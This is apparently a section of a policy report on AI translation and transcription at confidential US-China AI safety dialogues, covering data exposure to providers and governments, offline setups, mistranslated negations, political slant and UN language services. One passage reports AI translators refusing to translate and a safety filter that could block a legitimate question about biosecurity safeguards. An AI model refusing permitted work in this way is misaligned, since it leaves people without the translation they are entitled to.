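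Microphones also pick up private remarks. Stoller (2026), in *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares*, warns office workers that a recording may include offhand comments made after others have left the call. In a bilingual meeting, two Chinese participants who confer quietly beside an open microphone could find their conversation translated into English on the Americans' screens. An interpreter would usually realise the conversation was private and stop translating. Stoller reports that some organisations give the host a "kill switch" for sensitive moments, but the host has to notice the aside in time, which is difficult if they don't speak the language.

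2Civility, a site on professional conduct for American lawyers, recommends finding out where the data goes, how long the provider keeps it and whether the provider can train its models on it. Dialogue organisers could ask the same questions and find out which other companies handle the audio. They need all the answers, because a provider that promises not to train on a recording may still keep it for years.

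### Which governments can demand a recording

Even when talks are held in Singapore for neutrality, AI translation can send every word to a company under American or Chinese law. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the authorities use a warrant to demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Courts play a much larger part in the American system, but that may not reassure a Chinese official whose remarks are on an American server.

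A European provider looks more neutral, though it may rent its computers from an American cloud company. Loughborough University's *AI transcription tools* warns staff that many providers are outside the UK and the EU and may not meet British data protection standards. Even a provider that meets those standards may still have to hand over data under a warrant.

A leak could cause more than embarrassment. Guest and colleagues worry that outsiders may see participants as improperly dealing with adversaries, which could damage their careers. They also worry that dialogues could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful AI, and suggest guidelines against sharing technical details. A full transcript would make both problems worse, because it preserves careless technical answers that participants might otherwise forget.

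### Transcripts and the Chatham House Rule

According to Chatham House, the Rule protects the names and affiliations of speakers and of everyone else who took part. A transcript with names doesn't break the Rule while it stays among the participants, who already know who spoke. Sending it to an outside provider is harder to defend. The provider receives a copy, which weakens any argument that it is like a sound technician, who also hears everything. It would be better to ask the participants before sending it.

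Removing names may not be enough to protect anonymity. "When we tested this on our own model last month" can identify a company, and in a group of 25 people it may identify the speaker too. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers consider keeping the guest list secret or announcing only some names. An online account that holds the full list of invitations would undermine that secrecy.

Some organisations forbid such tools. IRI's *Recording transcription policy* bans members from recording or transcribing its meetings, even for personal use, because people share preliminary views that others could misattribute or take out of context. WHO's *External facing* (2026), part of its AI guidance for staff, is less strict. Staff may let an outside host transcribe a meeting with AI if they treat everything they share as public, but not if the meeting will discuss sensitive and confidential matters.

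A ban on private translation apps is hardest on participants who struggle with English, because people are most likely to open one when they have lost track of the discussion. If the organiser offers no alternative, these participants must either give up on following the discussion or break the rule in secret. Organisers who ban private apps should therefore provide a translation tool that everybody has agreed to.

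### Running the system offline

The agreed tool could be a laptop with no internet connection. The organisers would download a speech recognition model and a translation model before the meeting, then show the output on a screen connected by cable. The audio would not reach a provider that a government could order to hand it over.

The laptop would then need protection. Someone could install spyware before the meeting or seize the machine at a border afterwards, and the software might save files without the organisers' knowledge. The organisers could use a new laptop, let technicians from both sides inspect it, and wipe it before anyone leaves. This takes more effort than using a translation website, but both sides can watch each step, whereas they have to take a provider's word that it has deleted their data.

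An offline system will probably be less accurate, because a model small enough for a laptop usually makes more mistakes than the largest online models, especially with rare terms. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs models on its own premises for its translators and also uses a translation service through Microsoft's cloud, according to its *Implementation of Resolution 154 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022) and Resolution 1372* (2025). ITU has also built its own captioning system and planned to test in-house AI interpreting in mid-2026. Few non-profits have as many technical staff as ITU, but a meeting of machine-learning researchers probably includes somebody who can set up a translation model on a laptop.

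### Errors that sound right

Speech and translation models produce a likely sequence of words. If "safety" is only slightly more likely than "security" as the translation of 安全, the listener hears it in the same steady voice as a word with no close alternative. Fantinuoli points out that when the input is unclear, current systems typically give the most probable output with no sign of uncertainty, while an interpreter can signal doubt, ask for clarification or admit to having misheard. Interpreters under pressure sometimes bluff instead.

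In one example from the test by WHO's interpreters, Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas. The Arabic interpretation turned "Hamas" into "Ifer", which means nothing, and the AI's written transcript named the United States. The meaningless word is less dangerous, because listeners know they have missed something. A reader of the transcript could think that Spain had accused the United States of terrorism.

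The example also shows that the transcript may not match what listeners heard. WHO's testers often had to correct the transcripts against the audio because the two differed significantly. If participants later disagree about what someone said, a transcript made by the same system is poor evidence of what the other side heard.

Speech recognition can also invent text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran thousands of recordings through OpenAI's Whisper and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. Nearly 40% of the invented passages were harmful in some way, such as by describing violence that nobody had mentioned. Invented passages were more common in recordings with long pauses. Many of the speakers had a language disorder, and the tests date from 2023, so the rate doesn't carry over to a current system at a scientific meeting. The finding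 about pauses is still a reason for caution, because people speaking a second language often pause to search for words.

A missing "not" can do more damage than an invented sentence, because the result usually fits the conversation. For example, 我们不反对公布结果 means "we do not oppose publishing the results", but without the character 不 it means "we oppose publishing the results". Gongbo Tang and colleagues measured such errors in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). On written text, their systems translated about 93% of negations correctly from English into Chinese and about 92% from Chinese into English, and the most common error was leaving something out. Those systems are several generations old, so current ones should do better.

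AI translation can easily lose hedges in the same way. An official who agrees "in principle" (原则上同意) keeps the right to object to every detail. If the system drops the qualification, "we agree" still sounds natural, so listeners may not notice the error. Organisers can test a system for this in an hour by writing 30 sentences that each contain "not", "unless", "at most" or "in principle", having speakers from both sides read them aloud, and asking a bilingual colleague to check the results.

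During the meeting, the system could translate its output back into the speaker's language and show it on the speaker's screen. A Chinese official who had said 不反对 ("do not oppose") and saw 反对 ("oppose") would point out the error immediately. This won't catch every error. 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so if the system chooses "safety" when the official meant "security", the back-translation will still be 安全 and the official won't see the mistake.

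WHO recommended that staff who understand the languages attend any internal meeting that uses AI interpreting, and that organisers send a recording to WHO's interpreters for checking. Organisers of a dialogue can easily follow the first recommendation, but the second conflicts with confidentiality. Deleting the audio protects the speakers but removes the only proof of what they said. A written summary that participants correct before they leave avoids most of this conflict.

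### Politically sensitive wording

A system can recognise every word and still change the meaning because of how its developer trained it. The most visible form of this is refusal to translate. In 2024 CIOL, the British professional body for linguists, reported that Google researchers had found refusal to be the most common form of "verbosity", meaning output other than a plain translation. AI safety talks seem especially likely to provoke refusals. A scientist might ask, "If someone wanted your model's help to make this virus spread faster, what would stop them?" A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could block this one, even though it is about safeguards.

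People may not notice when an AI system softens a sentence, though they would notice if it refused to translate it. If a Chinese official says 坚决反对, "firmly oppose", and the system produces "have concerns about", the Americans may think there is room for compromise. Names are just as sensitive. Officials in Beijing say 台湾当局, "the Taiwan authorities", because they don't recognise a government there. Translating this as "the Taiwanese government" sounds natural in English, but it attributes to them a phrase they would never use.

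A model's country of origin may affect such choices. Chinese rules of 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. But that evaluation tested answers to questions, and translation leaves less room for political slant because it has to follow a source sentence. The centre also belongs to one of the two governments, and American models have their own slant from training on mostly English text.

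In official talks, the risk of exposing data would probably be enough for either side to reject the other's online model. Downloading the model and running it offline solves that problem but doesn't remove any slant in its translations. For an unofficial dialogue, a reasonable compromise is to run one American and one Chinese model on the same speech and show both translations. If they differ on a sensitive word, someone can ask the speaker what they meant, but a mistake that both models make will go unnoticed.

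Human interpreters also soften hostile remarks, and Fantinuoli counts doing so diplomatically as a professional skill, but advises that AI systems should avoid toning down or intensifying sensitive language unless the context requires it. In talks between governments, the stricter standard seems right for human interpreters as well, since a delegation may have carefully decided how harsh to be.

### Secrecy and responsibility

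The International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) binds its members to the strictest secrecy about any meeting that is not open to the public, and forbids them to profit from what they learn there. Interpreters who break this rule can lose their careers, and government interpreters may also face prosecution. An AI translation provider's duties come mainly from its contract. If its system reverses the meaning of an offer, the organiser might get a refund, but the company has nobody who was in the room and can explain what the speaker meant.

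Participants have long worried about what interpreters remember. After Donald Trump met Vladimir Putin in private in Helsinki in 2018, some Democrats in Congress wanted to question Trump's interpreter, Marina Gross, but did not succeed. If an AI translation provider stores a transcript, a court can order the provider to hand it over without having to decide whether an interpreter should testify.

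Having each side bring its own interpreter protects against error and bias more than against leaks, because two interpreters then hear everything. Governments have sometimes given up this protection for secrecy or convenience. When Richard Nixon met Mao Zedong in Beijing in February 1972, he relied on the Chinese side's interpreter and had none of his own to check the translation. A small dialogue that hires only one interpreter or AI service takes a similar risk.

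Human interpreters and translators can also make serious errors or leak confidential information. *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI* (2026) describes a trial in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia, where more than 200 interpreting errors were found in an Arabic-speaking witness's evidence. The trial continued only after a second interpreter had reviewed the evidence and the transcripts had been corrected. Participants in a dialogue with no record could not correct errors this way. In 2003, Katharine Gun, a Mandarin translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on UN delegations before the Iraq War.

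An interpreter can leak only what they have seen or heard, while a break-in at an AI translation provider could expose hundreds of meetings at once. Participants can also decide whether they trust an interpreter they have met, but they have much less basis for trusting a service whose subcontractors they can't name.

For written texts, organisations often deal with responsibility by labelling AI output and stating which version is official. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, labels the AI translations on its website into Spanish and French and states that the English version remains the official one (*Use of artificial intelligence on this website*). This approach would suit a dialogue's background papers, but it works badly for speech, because a listener who acts on a wrong interpretation has no official version to consult.

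### AI in the UN's language services

The UN already uses AI for translation and plans to use more. ITU describes a UN-wide initiative that aims to cut costs in translation workflows by 20% to 75% and to introduce AI interpreting in at least 10% of meetings. The interpreting target depends on member states' approval or applies where there would otherwise be no interpreting. Most of the potential savings are in documents. In 2024 ITU spent about 11.4 million Swiss francs on translation and related services and 1.2 million on interpreting.

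ITU's initial tests suggested that AI interpreting was not good enough for formal meetings, including those with negotiations. According to ITU's *Report on the Outcomes of the 17th Meeting* (2026), delegates who tried AI captions and interpreting at a meeting in January 2026 welcomed the improvements but thought the quality too low for formal meetings or for ITU's technical terms. These judgements are almost a year old, and neither document gives error rates. But ITU wants to save money, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults.

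On 24 November 2026, the UN spokesperson Stéphane Dujarric told journalists that the aim of AI was to make people more efficient, "always with a human in the loop". When pressed, he acknowledged that staff had been cut by about 20% the previous year and said that technology had led to posts being eliminated. A week later, Abdellaoui (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence at UN* that this promise meant little. Abdellaoui revises translations at the UN in Geneva and represents staff in their union. The article describes retirees' posts going unfilled and productivity standards rising, partly because managers expect gains from technology.

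It is an opinion piece by someone with an interest in protecting jobs, and it doesn't measure whether translations have got worse. Even without AI, budget cuts would have put pressure on posts. In July, Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026) reported that the UN planned no further layoffs for the time being.

Abdellaoui's argument about supervision is stronger than the evidence on jobs. A translator who checks fluent machine translation under a tight deadline may miss subtle errors and then be blamed for them. Abdellaoui wants staff to be able to reject unreliable output without retaliation, and asks who will supervise the machines if the UN stops training new translators. The UN's new framework on AI in language services acknowledges the danger of "de-professionalization" but is not binding.

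Translators also know when a phrase is deliberately vague and keep it that way, which Abdellaoui calls preserving "negotiated ambiguity". An AI system that makes the phrase clearer may undo a compromise that took delegates hours to reach, and a reviser who is short of time may welcome the clearer wording.

A dialogue's organisers should therefore decide what the person checking the AI translation is allowed to do. A bilingual student who spots an error in the captions can do little about it without permission to interrupt, even when the speaker is a former minister.

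### Four uses in a dialogue

| Situation | Reasonable use of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reading papers | Online tools for published work, an offline model for confidential drafts | A wrong sentence that reads well |
| Informal conversation | An offline translation app | Private remarks on a company's server |
| Plenary discussion | Offline captions or interpreting if there are no interpreters | An undetected error in an offer or objection |
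| Agreeing exact wording | Comparing the two versions offline | Two texts with different commitments |

AI translation is safest for reading published papers, because the text is already public and the reader has time to check the translation. Drafts need more care, because uploading a document can expose as much as recording a conversation.

When people use a translation app at dinner, they can usually repair a mistranslation by looking puzzled and trying again. Confidentiality is a greater problem, because people speak most freely at dinner and the app is on someone's own phone. Many phones can translate offline if the owner has downloaded the languages, so organisers could ask participants to download them before they travel. For a really sensitive conversation, two people are better off with a bilingual colleague they both trust, or speaking English slowly.

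In plenary discussion, professional interpreters are the best choice when the organisers can afford them. If they can't, offline captions help participants follow the presentations, and the chair can ask listeners to restate the important points during the debate afterwards. Everyone should know when the captioning is on. If the discussion turns to an unpublished weakness in a company's model, the chair can switch the captioning off and continue with whatever human help is available, though this will be slower.

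People should agree on the exact wording of a statement and have a translator or bilingual participants check each version. AI can also help check them. The Chinese translation of the 2026 London statement got two large numbers wrong by a factor of ten. A model comparing the two texts might well have flagged both in seconds, and a bilingual signatory could have confirmed the mistake just as quickly. Checking a false alarm would have taken that person a minute, and if the model had missed the errors, the statement would have been no worse than the one they signed.
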